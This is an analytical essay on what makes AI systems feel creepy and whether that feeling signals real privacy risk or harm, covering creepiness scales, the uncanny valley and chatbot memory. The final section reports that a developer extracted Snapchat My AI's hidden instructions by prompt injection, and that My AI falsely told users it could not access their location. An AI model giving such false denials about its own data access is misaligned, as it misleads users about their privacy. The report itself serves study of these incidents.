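# What makes AI behavior feel creepy, and whether the reaction tracks real risk

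## What a report of creepiness says and what it might be evidence of

Creepiness is unease about something whose threat, intention or meaning is unclear. People call mannequins, clowns and strangers who stare creepy, and now they say the same of AI systems. They usually do so when a system produces a personal detail they did not expect, acts almost but not quite like a person, or contradicts itself. A creepiness report is a person's statement, in a complaint, survey or interview, that a system felt creepy.

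*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an office worker who asks a chatbot to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her role at work, her relationship with her manager or what her illness is, yet a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can plausibly guess all three. To extend the paper's example, suppose that a week later Alice asks the same chatbot to plan a weekend trip, and it recommends short walks in view of her health. She complains to the chatbot's company that this was creepy. The company learns from her message that she felt uneasy, but it does not yet know what the system did, whether anyone broke a rule, or whether she is any worse off.

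### Anxiety about an ambiguous threat

Later researchers mostly build on a psychological account of what makes people creepy. *On the nature of creepiness* (McAndrew and Koehnke, 2016) argues that creepiness is the anxiety a person feels when they cannot tell whether there is something to fear, or what sort of threat it might be. McAndrew and Koehnke contrast this with a mugger who points a gun and demands money. He is terrifying, but most people would not call him creepy, because his victim knows what the threat is. An odd stranger who has done nothing overtly threatening is harder to deal with. Running away would be rude if he is harmless, and staying could be dangerous if he isn't, so the other person hesitates and keeps watching him. On this account, the feeling serves to keep people watchful.

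The same account gives a reason to expect false alarms. Someone who hears a noise in a dark alley and braces for an attacker loses little if it was a stray cat, but could lose a great deal by ignoring a real attacker. McAndrew and Koehnke conclude that humans evolved to err on the side of detecting threats, which would mean that much of what people find creepy is harmless.

The evidence is an online survey of 1,341 people. Respondents imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy", then rated from 1 to 5 how likely that person was to show each of 44 behaviors and physical features. Watching the friend before approaching scored 4.55, touching the friend often 4.24, and asking for personal details about the friend's family 4.09. Respondents also rated their agreement with a separate set of statements. They agreed strongly (4.33) that a creepy person makes them uncomfortable because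 they cannot predict what that person will do. They were less ready to assume bad intentions (2.74, a little below the midpoint), and only 8.6% thought that most creepy people know they are creepy. About 95% said a creepy person was more likely to be a man. Respondents rated clowns the creepiest of 21 occupations, just ahead of taxidermists.

These results fit the ambiguous-threat account but are a weak test of it. Respondents did not meet anyone, and the researchers did not vary how ambiguous a threat was to see whether unease followed. One supporting result is also weak. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed (2.96) that they usually understand a creepy person's intentions, which does not seem to show that understanding someone makes them less creepy. The sample has problems too, most of which McAndrew and Koehnke acknowledge. People chose to take part, many through Facebook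 or a link from a friend, 1,029 of them were women, and the survey did not ask for nationality. All the questions were about people, not machines.

The cues that respondents associated with creepiness complicate the question of whether it tracks risk. They included watching and touching, which might well be evidence of a person's plans, but also greasy hair, bulging eyes, long fingers and mental illness, which are poor guides to whether a particular person is dangerous.

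McCall, Schofield and colleagues (2022), in *The underwood project*, came closer to a test. They put 140 people through a virtual building with dark rooms, footsteps and hints of an unseen presence, then asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each of 14 words described the experience. "Creepy" had the highest average rating (65) and "unpredictable" the second highest (59), while "frightening" averaged 53. Heart rate rose in the rooms that participants found more threatening, but ratings of creepiness and unpredictability had no significant effect of their own. This is some evidence that creepiness differs from plain fear. But the team borrowed heavily from horror games, so participants may have rated "creepy" highly because they already associated the word with such settings.

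A more basic objection is that many ambiguous threats aren't creepy. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2024), in *What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?*, lists a footbridge that may not hold, an aggressive dog that may be able to jump its fence, and a stranger's cough that may be infectious. He and the horror scholar Mathias Clasen propose an amendment, that the ambiguity has to come from a mind that is hard to read. If the stranger coughed uncaringly into other people's faces, he might well become creepy, because onlookers would start to wonder what he was thinking and what else he might do.

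Alice's case fits the amended version fairly well, whether or not a chatbot has a mind. As Kjeldgaard-Christiansen notes, people can also be suspicious of the interests a technology serves. Alice may be wondering what the company wants with her health.

### Memory, inference and personalization

Several mechanisms could have produced the remark about short walks. Memory here means facts from earlier conversations that a system stores and reuses. For example, Alice might have mentioned a fever while drafting her email, and the chatbot might have stored that fact and brought it up a week later. Inference means a conclusion about a user that the user did not state, such as that Alice has a lasting health problem. Monteiro and colleagues describe the two as successive steps, in which a system first extracts facts from messages and then derives further claims from those facts. Personalization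 means using either one to adapt output to a particular user.

Memory and inference can be hard to tell apart in practice. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT once for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. Since then, the chatbot has "remembered" that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. But people leave out ingredients for many reasons, so the dislike is a small inference that ChatGPT stored as a memory.

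The word "memory" is also imprecise about where information is stored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates three layers: the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people chat; the text of the current conversation, along with anything else the product includes in the prompt; and storage outside the model, such as logs and profiles, from which the product adds selected items to later prompts. Only this outside storage would carry information about Alice's fever from one chat to another. In ChatGPT, it can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A list of sources may appear under a personalized reply, which can help a user trace a remark, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

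### Feeling, belief, norm violation and harm

Complaints like Alice's tend to conflate four things: a feeling of unease, a belief about what the system did, a norm violation (conduct that breaks a rule or a reasonable expectation) and a harm (an actual setback to someone's interests). Any of these can occur without the others.

Suppose Alice told the chatbot months ago to remember that she has asthma, and has since forgotten. The remark about short walks gives her a jolt before she has formed any theory about it, so she has the feeling without a belief. She could also have a belief without the feeling. For example, she might wrongly assume that the chatbot has seen her medical file, and she wouldn't mind.

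People form such beliefs on little evidence. Langer and König (2018) present a questionnaire for measuring creepiness in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*. They showed 300 Americans a video in which a computer freezes and a stranger who already knows about the problem calls before the owner has sent a text asking a friend for help. Some viewers concluded that hackers had locked the computer, some concluded that the caller had seen the text, and some mainly blamed the owner for switching the computer off.

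Beliefs about chatbots vary just as much. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought the memory lasted only as long as the chat window, while others thought their conversations went into the model's training data. Users who think the memory ends with the chat have no innocent explanation ready when a detail from an old chat turns up in a new one.

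Something like this may explain complaints in 2025, when NDTV, an Indian news channel, reported that ChatGPT was greeting users by name although they had never told it their names. One user called it "insanely creepy" and another a weird invasion of privacy. OpenAI's current help page says that when chat history is on, ChatGPT may use the account name that the product already displays. This doesn't establish what happened to those users in 2025, but it shows how their unease could be real and the suspicion behind it mistaken. Unease can also come with a correct belief. In Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, the writer recalls being taken aback when ChatGPT asked whether a question was about a patient or a grandchild. The writer had grandchildren and realized at once that the chatbot had remembered them.

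A norm violation can go unnoticed. OpenAI says in its help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it trains ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Suppose Alice's chatbot is trained this way but stores the fact that she had a fever anyway, and never mentions it again. Alice suspects nothing, feels no unease and comes to no harm, but the chatbot has still done what the company said it was trained not to do.

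Storage of this kind seems to be common. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request, and 35% of the users had health information stored. Both figures are approximate, because the researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", and used a language model to label the contents, with 74% average agreement with human annotators. They did not ask whether anyone felt uneasy. It is also unclear how firm the rule is, because OpenAI warns on its memory page that sensitive information can appear in Memory if a user shares it.

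Norms other than company rules also apply. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use memory, reports an interview with a user who had deliberately opened a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal issue carried into the new task. Alice could reasonably expect the same of a chat about a weekend trip. One way to check such expectations is contextual integrity, a theory that judges the use of information by the norms of the setting in which someone gave it.

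Harm can also occur without creepiness or a clear breach of any rule. Alice asks a chatbot for a home remedy, and it suggests a common one that reacts badly with a medicine she never mentioned. She is hurt, though nothing seemed strange to her and it would be hard to name a rule that anyone broke.

European law distinguishes sharply between a broken norm and a harm. Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, used an algorithm to estimate the political affinities of the Austrian population. One man, who had not consented, said that the party affinity it assigned to him left him upset and exposed, although the company had not passed the data on. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that compensation requires not only a breach of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) but also damage and a causal link between the two, as summarized in its *Mere infringement of the GDPR does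 not give rise to a right* (2023).

But the court also declined to set a minimum level of seriousness for the damage. According to the law firm CMS, the court added in September 2025 that worry or annoyance over an unauthorized transfer of personal data can count as damage if the person proves it. So unease can itself be a harm, at least in law. But if every instance counted, every sincere report of creepiness would be right about harm by definition, so a useful test has to check for some setback beyond the unease.

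### Creepiness as a warning sign

A smoke detector is a simpler warning sign than a report of creepiness, but both can be judged the same way. The relevant measures are how often the detector sounds when there is a fire, how often it sounds when there is none, and what share of its alarms are for real fires. That share, called the predictive value, depends heavily on how common fires are. If burnt toast sets off the detector every week and the household has a fire once in a generation, most of the alarms will be false even if the detector catches every fire.

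For creepiness, a false alarm is a report where the problem under test is absent, and a miss is a problem that nobody reported as creepy. If the ambiguous-threat account is right, both should be frequent. The dark alley example shows why false alarms would be. The mugger is a miss because the danger is too plain to be creepy, and the fever unmentioned in Alice's account is a miss because she has no cue to react to. A company that investigates every complaint can learn how many were false alarms, but it can't find misses that way because nobody complained about them.

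Whether a report is a false alarm also depends on which problem it is supposed to indicate. If the chatbot stored Alice's fever against the company's own rule and nothing came of it, she was right to suspect a broken norm and wrong if she feared harm. Whether creepiness signals a broken norm is therefore a separate question from whether it signals harm or a higher risk of harm, and the two may have different answers. Risk here covers both how probable a harm is and how large.

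Someone assessing a report like Alice's would first record her reaction, before explanations and follow-up questions change how she describes it. They would then look for the cause, which may be the system's human likeness, its unpredictable or contradictory behavior, or the information it holds and infers about her. Once the cause is reasonably clear, they can check whether the conduct broke a norm. They would then need to search separately for harms that cause no unease, because complaints won't reveal them. They would wait until after these steps to decide how much the report should change their estimate of risk, and how to respond. If complaints later drop, the company may have fixed the problem, or its users may just have got used to it.

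## Recording the reaction so that it can be used

If the company that received Alice's complaint asked her to rate the remark about short walks from 1 to 5 for creepiness, a 4 could mean several things. People use "creepy" for threat, strangeness, unpredictability and the unknown, which is why Yip et al. (2019) chose the word for their study of what children find frightening in technology.

When a word is vague, psychologists usually ask people how far they agree with several narrower statements and combine the answers into a score. Researchers have built three such scales for creepiness. A scale is reliable if the answers to its items are consistent with each other and stay consistent when the same person fills it in again later. It is valid if the score tracks what it is supposed to measure, which researchers can only check by comparing the score with something outside the scale. Their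 choice of comparison limits what a high score can be evidence of.

### A scale for situations

Langer and König's Creepiness of Situation Scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about emotional creepiness, such as having a queasy feeling or sensing something shady. The other five are about "creepy ambiguity", such as not knowing how to judge the situation or what to expect. The researchers developed the scale in four studies with 882 American and German participants. The first three studies used the video of the frozen computer and the oddly well-timed phone call.

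The scale is reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items move together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 in the American sample and 0.87 in the first German one. The scale's two halves correlated at about 0.5, so someone can be quite confused by a situation without feeling very queasy about it.

That split could help a company handle complaints. In the third study, with 153 Germans, viewers who thought the situation was less transparent scored higher on ambiguity (a correlation of -0.34), but the link with emotional creepiness was weak and not statistically significant (-0.14). Langer and König suggest that explaining a system may reduce the confusion, while the bad feeling may need another remedy. This evidence is only correlational, because everyone watched the same video and the study didn't compare viewers who got an explanation with viewers who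 didn't.

The third study, also the main test of validity, compared creepiness scores with other things the same viewers reported. Scores rose with privacy concerns (0.36) and computer anxiety (0.27), fell with a sense of control (-0.39), and had no significant link with extraversion or conscientiousness. This is decent evidence that the scale measures a kind of unease about technology. But a viewer's privacy concern is an opinion about what happened, and the video never reveals how the caller knew about the problem.

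The researchers started with 14 statements and dropped four that did not fit the scale's two-part structure. One of the four, about not knowing whether one's treatment was OK, was related to both halves of the scale. That is a normal statistical reason to drop an item, but it was also the statement that came closest to describing a broken norm.

For the fourth study, a male and a female experimenter approached 128 people in a public place, either between 3 and 6 p.m. or between 10 p.m. and midnight. Polite but unsmiling, they asked each person to fill in a questionnaire, which was the creepiness scale. People approached at night reported more creepiness, about 2.9 on average against 2.4 during the day, and women reported more than men. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants rated the female experimenter as creepier, possibly because people expect women to smile more.

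The request was equally harmless at 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., so the extra creepiness at night did not reflect extra danger from the experimenters. People may still have been sensible to be warier at night, if strangers who approach then are more often a threat. The scale measured how the situation looked to them, as its designers intended, but it doesn't measure whether the stranger was dangerous.

### A scale for unfamiliar devices

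In *Creepy Technology*, Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021) designed the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to rate a product instead of a situation, so that designers could compare prototypes. They began with ten focus groups totaling 32 people. The first two groups tried four wearable devices, and the other eight concentrated on the one that had seemed creepiest, a prototype that measures muscle activity through electrodes on the skin.

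From these discussions and earlier research, the team wrote a list of statements, which grew to 61 after experts commented on it. They then asked 209 people to rate one of four odd research prototypes, among them a circuit board for the skin and a remote-controlled bottom wiper. Factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to go together, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups:

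- Implied malice: the designer had immoral intentions; the design is unethical.
- Undesirability: other people would laugh at me for using this in public; I would feel uneasy wearing it in public; it looks bizarre.
- Unpredictability: it looks as expected (reverse-scored); I don't know what it is for; it has a clear purpose (reverse-scored).

Each statement gets 1 to 7 points. The two malice statements count one and a half times, so that the three groups have equal weight, and totals run from 9 to 63.

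To check the scale's validity, Woźniak and colleagues showed 100 people a video of someone logging in to a computer, either by typing a password or with a headset that reads brain waves. The keyboard averaged 22 and the headset 35, so the scale can distinguish a very familiar device from a strange one. But answering every statement neutrally gives a score of 36, so even the headset, chosen as the example of a creepy technology, averaged slightly below neutral. A score means little by itself, and Woźniak and colleagues recommend using the scale to compare technologies within the same context.

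They also compared the creepiness scale with questionnaires on technology acceptance and general trust in technology. The correlations were mostly low to medium, which suggests that creepiness is more than dislike of a product or distrust of technology. Twenty people rated a small robotic toy twice, at least two weeks apart, and gave it fairly similar scores both times.

For complaints about chatbots, the more serious limitation is that the scale is meant for first encounters. The paper leaves open whether it works once people are used to a product. It also cautions that the participants were mostly Western and that "creepy" is hard to translate into many languages. None of the eight statements mentions data, and the paper recommends more specialized questionnaires when privacy is the main worry. Alice had used her chatbot before, and she was bothered by how it used her information.

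### A scale for voice assistants

The voice-assistant scale in *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to Alice's concerns. Its seven statements touch on both norm violation and harm. They include that the assistant collects too much data about the user, behaves deceptively, does things that are not in the user's best interest, does not follow social norms, and could accidentally harm users. But the scale still measures users' beliefs, and most people can't see what data an assistant collects. An assistant that quietly recorded everything and behaved politely might not be rated as creepy.

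The team based its first 51 statements on 381 passages about creepiness from 167 papers. It expanded the list to 88 after comments from four experts, then used a factor analysis of 198 people's answers to cut it to seven. To validate these seven, the team staged two videos. One showed a voice assistant doing ordinary things such as playing music. The other showed a futuristic assistant whispering at odd moments and correcting itself in mid-conversation, two behaviors that earlier research had found creepy. People who had used voice assistants gave the futuristic one an average score of 34 out of 49 and the ordinary one 22.

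This is a fairly easy test, because the team wrote the scripts to include aspects of all seven statements. The scale also correlated well with the earlier technology scale (0.74 in one experiment and 0.68 in another). It correlated even more strongly, but negatively, with a questionnaire on how usable the assistant seemed (-0.77 and -0.78). Phinnemore and colleagues had predicted a negative relationship, since creepier assistants may well seem less usable. With a correlation this strong, though, it is hard to rule out that people who dislike an assistant simply mark it down on everything.

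When half the sample had never used a voice assistant, the seven answers did not fit the expected statistical pattern well enough, so the team repeated the validation with 100 experienced users, and the fit was good. Non-users had given the ordinary assistant a score of 26, compared with 22 from users. Phinnemore and colleagues conclude that non-users find all voice assistants creepy. That seems too strong, since 26 is below the neutral score of 28 and non-users still rated the futuristic assistant ten points higher. Still, the two groups gave different scores to the same assistant in the same video, so scores from new and experienced users are not directly comparable.

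### Two attempts with robots

The technology scale worked less well when another group applied it to social robots. In *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*, Turner, Bowen and colleagues scored six commercial robots based on the robots' websites and advertising videos. They also ranked the robots by creepiness without looking at the scores. For four of the five raters, this ranking differed significantly from the one based on their scores. Some of the scale's wording also didn't fit robots. One statement was about wearing the product in public, and each rater reinterpreted it in their own way.

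Their most relevant criticism is that a robot can make a good first impression and still have unethical practices behind it, which the scale would capture poorly. That seems right, given what the eight statements cover. But the study is weak evidence for it, because the five raters were the paper's own authors, and they read marketing material without auditing what any robot did with data. It is also unclear whether the scores missed the problem. The highest average (32.5) went to ElliQ, a companion robot for older people and the one whose handling of personal data worried the raters. The lowest (25) went to KettyBot, a restaurant robot that all five had encountered before.

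An overlapping team then tried to make a robot creepy on purpose. In *It Almost Wanted to Hurt Someone* (Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues, 2026), they designed a robot called Spike using features that earlier studies had linked to unease. Spike was a navy-blue column 93 cm tall with a spiky crest, a distorted face, twitching eyes and jerky movements. After watching it roam a pen, 104 people, most of them teenagers, filled in a general questionnaire about robots. The average "disturbance" score was 3.4, below the scale's midpoint of 4, and individual scores covered the full range from 1 to 7.

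People's own descriptions varied just as much, from angry and unfriendly to cool and cute. The team asked each person for three words about Spike and collected 435 words. "Angry" came up 28 times, "scary" 18, "cool" 16 and "creepy" only 6. The team suggests that angry and scary are near-synonyms of creepy. But if creepiness depends on an unclear threat, as McAndrew and Koehnke argue, an obviously angry robot may be unpleasant without being creepy.

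Most of the people whom Spike unsettled used words other than "creepy", so searching complaints for that word could miss many reports of creepiness. Spike's results also show that a rating depends a lot on the person giving it. If a single visitor had given Spike a 7, the designers would have learned little about how the next visitor would react.

### What nobody compared the scales with

The validation studies compared creepiness scores with other questionnaires and with examples that the researchers already considered creepy. None compared the scores with an audit of what a system did with people's data, or followed users to see whether those with higher scores later came to harm. Langer and König leave predictive validity, meaning whether scores predict anything later, to future research. *The Nuances of Creepiness* (Jarsve, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) has since reviewed the subject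 systematically, and its five authors include two creators of the technology scale. But there appears to be no published test of any of the three scales against audited data practices or later harm.

To test whether creepiness scores track real risk, independent auditors could examine, say, thirty chatbots and record which ones broke their own privacy policies. Users who had not seen the results would then rate the chatbots, and researchers would check whether the offenders scored higher. To find out whether the scores also predict harm, researchers would have to follow users for months and count events such as fraud, leaked secrets or bad medical decisions. Until someone does this, a high score is good evidence that users feel uneasy, but it is unknown how well it indicates anything else.

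*Not Forgotten* (2026), which used a different questionnaire, comes a little closer because it varied what the system remembered. In the experiment, 43 people rated two versions of a humanoid robot head called Kim, one with a personalized memory and one without. The average rating for "creepy" was 4.23 without the memory and 4.19 with it. Going by the reported statistics, the memory is unlikely to have raised that rating by more than about a quarter of a point. The average rating for "trustworthy" rose from 3.21 without the memory to 4.09 with it.

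So a system can make more use of personal information without changing how creepy people say it is. This doesn't show that ratings would stay the same if a system misused the information, since a robot that remembers its visitors doesn't necessarily break a norm. Kim's appearance may also have affected the ratings more than anything it remembered.

### Taking down a single complaint

Suppose Alice gives the remark about short walks a 4 out of 5, and then fills in two of the scales. On the situation scale, she averages 4 for emotional creepiness because she felt uneasy but not threatened. She averages 6 for ambiguity because she has no idea how the chatbot came up with the remark. Her overall score is 5, a bit above the 4.5 or so that viewers gave the video of the mysterious phone call.

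On the technology scale, she is unsure about the designer's intentions, so she gives the two malice statements 3 and 4, which add 10.5 points after weighting. Nobody would laugh at her for using a chatbot, so undesirability adds only 4. She knows what a chatbot is for, so unpredictability adds another 4. Her total of 18.5 is below the average for logging in by typing a password, even though the same chatbot remark scores as creepier than a surveillance scare on the other scale.

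The rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show any of this, or how users' reasons differ. Ben, another customer, might give the same chatbot a 4 because its voice sighed before answering him. The company could average the two ratings, but it would need to check stored data for Alice's complaint and the voice settings for Ben's.

Ratings are useful when many people answer the same question about two versions of a product, as they did with Kim. For a single complaint, a few open questions are more useful. The person taking the complaint should first let the user describe the reaction in their own words, without suggesting "creepy", and note how long the user has used the product. Four further questions cover most of what an investigator will need. No study has tested this set, but each question covers something the scales miss.

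1. **What exactly did the system output?** The record should include the full reply, the messages before it, the date, and whether features such as memory or connected apps were on. Alice's complaint said that the chatbot knew about her illness. The reply she pastes in says only that it kept the walks short "given your health", which is vaguer and might be a guess.
2. **What does the user think happened?** Alice thinks that the company has bought her medical records. The person taking the complaint should write this down as her belief and not correct it yet, because an early explanation could change her answers to the other questions.
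3. **What was surprising about it?** Alice might be surprised that the chatbot had the information at all, that it drew a conclusion from it, or that it raised the subject while planning a holiday. She says it was the last of these, and that she wouldn't have minded in another email about sick leave. This gives the company an expectation to check.
4. **What does the user fear will happen next?** Alice's employer pays for her account, and she is afraid that her manager can read the chats. A rating would never have brought this up, and the company can check it the same day by looking at who has access to the account.

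## When the cause is human likeness, unpredictability or contradiction

Ben, who gave the chatbot a 4 because its voice sighed, has a different kind of complaint from Alice's. The sigh didn't depend on any fact about him, so the company wouldn't find the cause in the data it stores about him. The voice software may have learned to sigh from recordings of people, a designer may have added the sigh, or it may be a fault. Ben can't tell which, and a person who sighed at him would probably be tired or annoyed.

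### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how people react to humanlike objects. He suggested that people like an object more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human but slightly wrong. Then their liking collapses and the object seems cold and eerie. He thought liking would recover only as the object became indistinguishable from a person. Researchers call the dip the uncanny valley, and Mori expected movement to deepen it. He had no data and based the curve on his own experience and conjecture.

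Researchers still disagree about why humanlike machines can feel creepy. Some blame category confusion, where people struggle to decide whether they are looking at a human or a machine. Others blame mismatched features, such as lifelike skin around artificial eyes. A related idea is that a realistic face leads people to judge it more strictly by human standards, so they notice small flaws they would forgive in a cartoon.

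*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 results from 72 studies. The average effect was about one standard deviation (1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22), which is large for psychology. The true effect is probably smaller, because effects in the least precise quarter of the studies averaged more than twice those in the rest. Another 26 studies qualified but were left out because they gave too little information, mostly about results that were not statistically significant. However, a separate statistical test found no sign of publication bias.

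Much of the evidence also comes from pictures or videos of existing robots, characters and people, which differ in lighting, gaze and expression as well as in human likeness. When Diel and colleagues looked only at studies that had standardized such details, they no longer found a significant effect for this type of comparison.

Category confusion alone doesn't seem to explain why things feel eerie. Researchers often test it by blending two images in small steps. Blends of a human with a robot, an animal or a cartoon tended to be eerie, but blends of a human face with a matching computer-generated face did not, even though they should also be hard to categorize. The evidence for mismatched features was no stronger, since swapping features between more and less realistic faces had no significant effect. Distorting a face's proportions had the largest effect (1.46), though this comes from only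 four papers. Animal faces can also seem uncanny, so human likeness can't be the whole explanation.

Evidence from real robots is less clear. *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, pooled 131 evaluations of robots from studies published through 2020, with 3,556 participants in total. Likability rose with human likeness and leveled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. The analysis did not find the drop in likability that Mori predicted, but it could not rule it out, because hardly any robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness. A third of the evaluations were of a single model, NAO. Moving robots seemed more human than static ones but no more or less likable.

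Likability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Diel and colleagues argue that people tend to rate anything closer to human more favorably, so an android can seem uncanny and still get a decent likability score. They recommend asking about eeriness directly.

None of this makes an eerie face a useful sign of danger. Most participants reacted to pictures and videos that could not hurt them, and a researcher can make a face eerier by moving its eyes in an image editor. If Ben had complained about an avatar's face, the company would have learned little except that it had a design problem.

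### Machines that seem to have feelings

A text chatbot has no face, so most of these explanations don't apply to it. One explanation that might apply is Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's 2012 proposal that people find a machine uncanny when it seems to have conscious experiences. The two psychologists also proposed that people find a human uncanny if that person seems to lack such experiences.

According to Diel and colleagues, the study used videos of an android, a written description of a supercomputer and a photograph of a man. The results supported both proposals, and another team replicated them in 2020. The supercomputer is the most relevant to chatbots because participants only read about it, so its appearance could not have been what unsettled them.

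The meta-analysis provides little evidence on this idea, because Diel and colleagues left out studies that did not try to trace Mori's curve, including Gray and Wegner's. But they did pool six results in which participants rated how alive, responsive or conscious a figure seemed. The effect was large (1.26) with one outlier excluded, but it fell to 0.70 and was no longer statistically significant when they included the outlier.

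If Gray and Wegner are right, Ben's unease is evidence that the voice made the system seem to have feelings, not that the system feels anything or is dangerous. The company can still find out whether someone chose the sigh to make the product seem more human. If so, Ben has noticed a deliberate design choice, and the company can ask whether users would accept it if they knew.

### What people complain about

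Experiments on eerie faces may mislead us about what bothers people outside the laboratory. For *Understanding #CreepyTech*, Ramirez Gomez, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) collected English-language tweets that used "creepy" with "tech" or "technology", and kept the 827, posted between 2009 and 2020, that named a technology and gave a reason. Robots came up in 148 of these tweets, but only 25 of the 827 objected to a humanlike design, while 161 mentioned surveillance and 90 mentioned location tracking or similar services. Another 58 described behavior the user didn't expect, such as a surprising answer or no answer.

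The team also coded the setting of each complaint, and found that technical and contextual reasons were hard to separate. People objected to biometric scanning in a supermarket, to robots as sex toys, and to facial recognition trained on social media photos. Ramirez Gomez and colleagues point out that people may accept health monitoring for their own benefit but find it creepy when an insurer uses it to raise premiums. A company that records only which feature caused a complaint would miss how the setting contributed.

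The counts are rough because the search would have missed a tweet that called Alexa creepy without using the word "tech" or "technology", and the team discarded complaints that gave no clear reason. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and the data end about two years before ChatGPT appeared. The team also recorded what people believed without checking it, so the 161 tweets about surveillance may not all describe real surveillance.

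Children pay more attention to how a device looks and acts. Yip, Sobel and colleagues (2019), in *Laughing is Scary, but Farting is Cute*, held four design sessions with 11 children aged 7 to 11 and interviewed eight of them. The children built creepy and trustworthy gadgets from craft materials, and judged real and imaginary products by standing along a line from "creepy" to "not creepy". Five things put them off: deception, an ominous appearance, lack of control, mimicry and unpredictability. These bothered the children because they feared that the technology would physically hurt them or come between them and their parents.

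The title refers to a distinction the children drew between two noises. They found it creepy for a machine to laugh, especially at night, because laughter can be friendly or malicious. They didn't mind a machine farting at any hour, because farting has no motive behind it. This fits the idea that creepiness comes from a mind that is hard to read. But it doesn't test that idea independently, because the researchers counted "scary" as "creepy" whenever a child used it for an uncertain threat.

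The children's sense of what was creepy was a poor guide to privacy risks. Most of them wanted to own Woobo, a cuddly robot with a microphone and an internet connection, because it looked cute. A pleasant appearance can hide a feature that parents would want to know about. The children did not bring up targeted advertising or data mining, and they said little in response to some leading questions about data collection. They also tended to trust whatever devices their parents used. The group was small, and the children were friends or siblings with years of practice in design sessions, so other children may react differently.

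Mimicry is one case where an odd impression can be useful. The children disliked the idea of a robot vacuum cleaner calling them in a parent's voice, partly because they might believe it. If a caller claims to be a child's mother but sounds slightly wrong, the child has a reason to suspect an impostor, because the voice doesn't fit the claim. She can check the claim by calling her mother back.

### Unpredictable behavior

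Unpredictable behavior may be a sign of anything from a harmless bug to a serious failure. In August 2023 My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, posted a "story", which only human users were supposed to be able to do. One user asked why the story was a video of "the wall and ceiling in their house", according to TechRadar's *Snapchat AI shenanigans caused by glitch not sentience, says company*. Snap, the app's maker, said My AI had had a temporary outage. That doesn't explain why an outage would make a chatbot post anything, or what the video showed.

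In September 2024, ChatGPT seemed to be starting conversations by itself. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears*, OpenAI said the model was trying to answer user messages that had failed to send properly and appeared blank, either with a generic reply or by drawing on its memory of the user. Some Reddit users warned others to be careful what they told the chatbot, while one called it "kinda awesome".

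The My AI incident looks more serious than the ChatGPT one because My AI took an action, posting a story, rather than just giving a strange reply. An odd reply may need only a bug fix, but when a system does something it should not be able to do, the company needs to find out what else it has permission to do.

Sometimes a chatbot behaves unexpectedly because its model has been updated. In May 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to give more personalized answers with fewer emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can trigger a backlash. Anyone investigating a complaint should therefore check whether it came just after an update.

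### My AI and the nearest McDonald's

A system is inconsistent when its behavior doesn't match what it says about itself or how it behaved at another time. Inconsistency differs from unpredictability because an investigator can compare two specific things. The two best-known cases, both from 2023, are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave, but they show how to separate a justified suspicion from a mistaken one.

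In April 2023 Snap began offering its chatbot, My AI, to all of Snapchat's 750 million monthly users. When people asked whether it knew where they were, it said it couldn't access their location. In one exchange it then told the user where the nearest McDonald's was. The user posted screenshots, complaining that the chatbot had "tried to gaslight me", and the post drew more than a million views. Kahn and Robison (2023) got similar results when they tried it themselves for *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*.

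David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by using a prompt injection, a message designed to override such instructions. The hidden instructions included the user's city and local time, and a line directing My AI not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. Kahn and Robison write that Snap seems to have told the chatbot to deny having the information, but the line they quote only limits when the chatbot should mention the location. The model may have produced the false denial without being instructed to.

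Snap's *An Explainer* (2023), published five days after their article, said that My AI collected no new location data and could use a location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat. Snap also said it had updated the chatbot to make clear when it had access to a user's location. Users who thought the chatbot had given them false information were correct, but if Snap's account is right, those who suspected secret tracking were mistaken.

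Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that My AI could not have been lying, because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. She still thought it very reasonable to expect straightforward information from a chatbot about its privacy settings. So Snap could have broken a reasonable expectation even if nobody meant to deceive users. Snap's written description of My AI disclosed that the chatbot had access to city-level location. The correct answer was therefore already public, which if anything makes the chatbot's denial worse.

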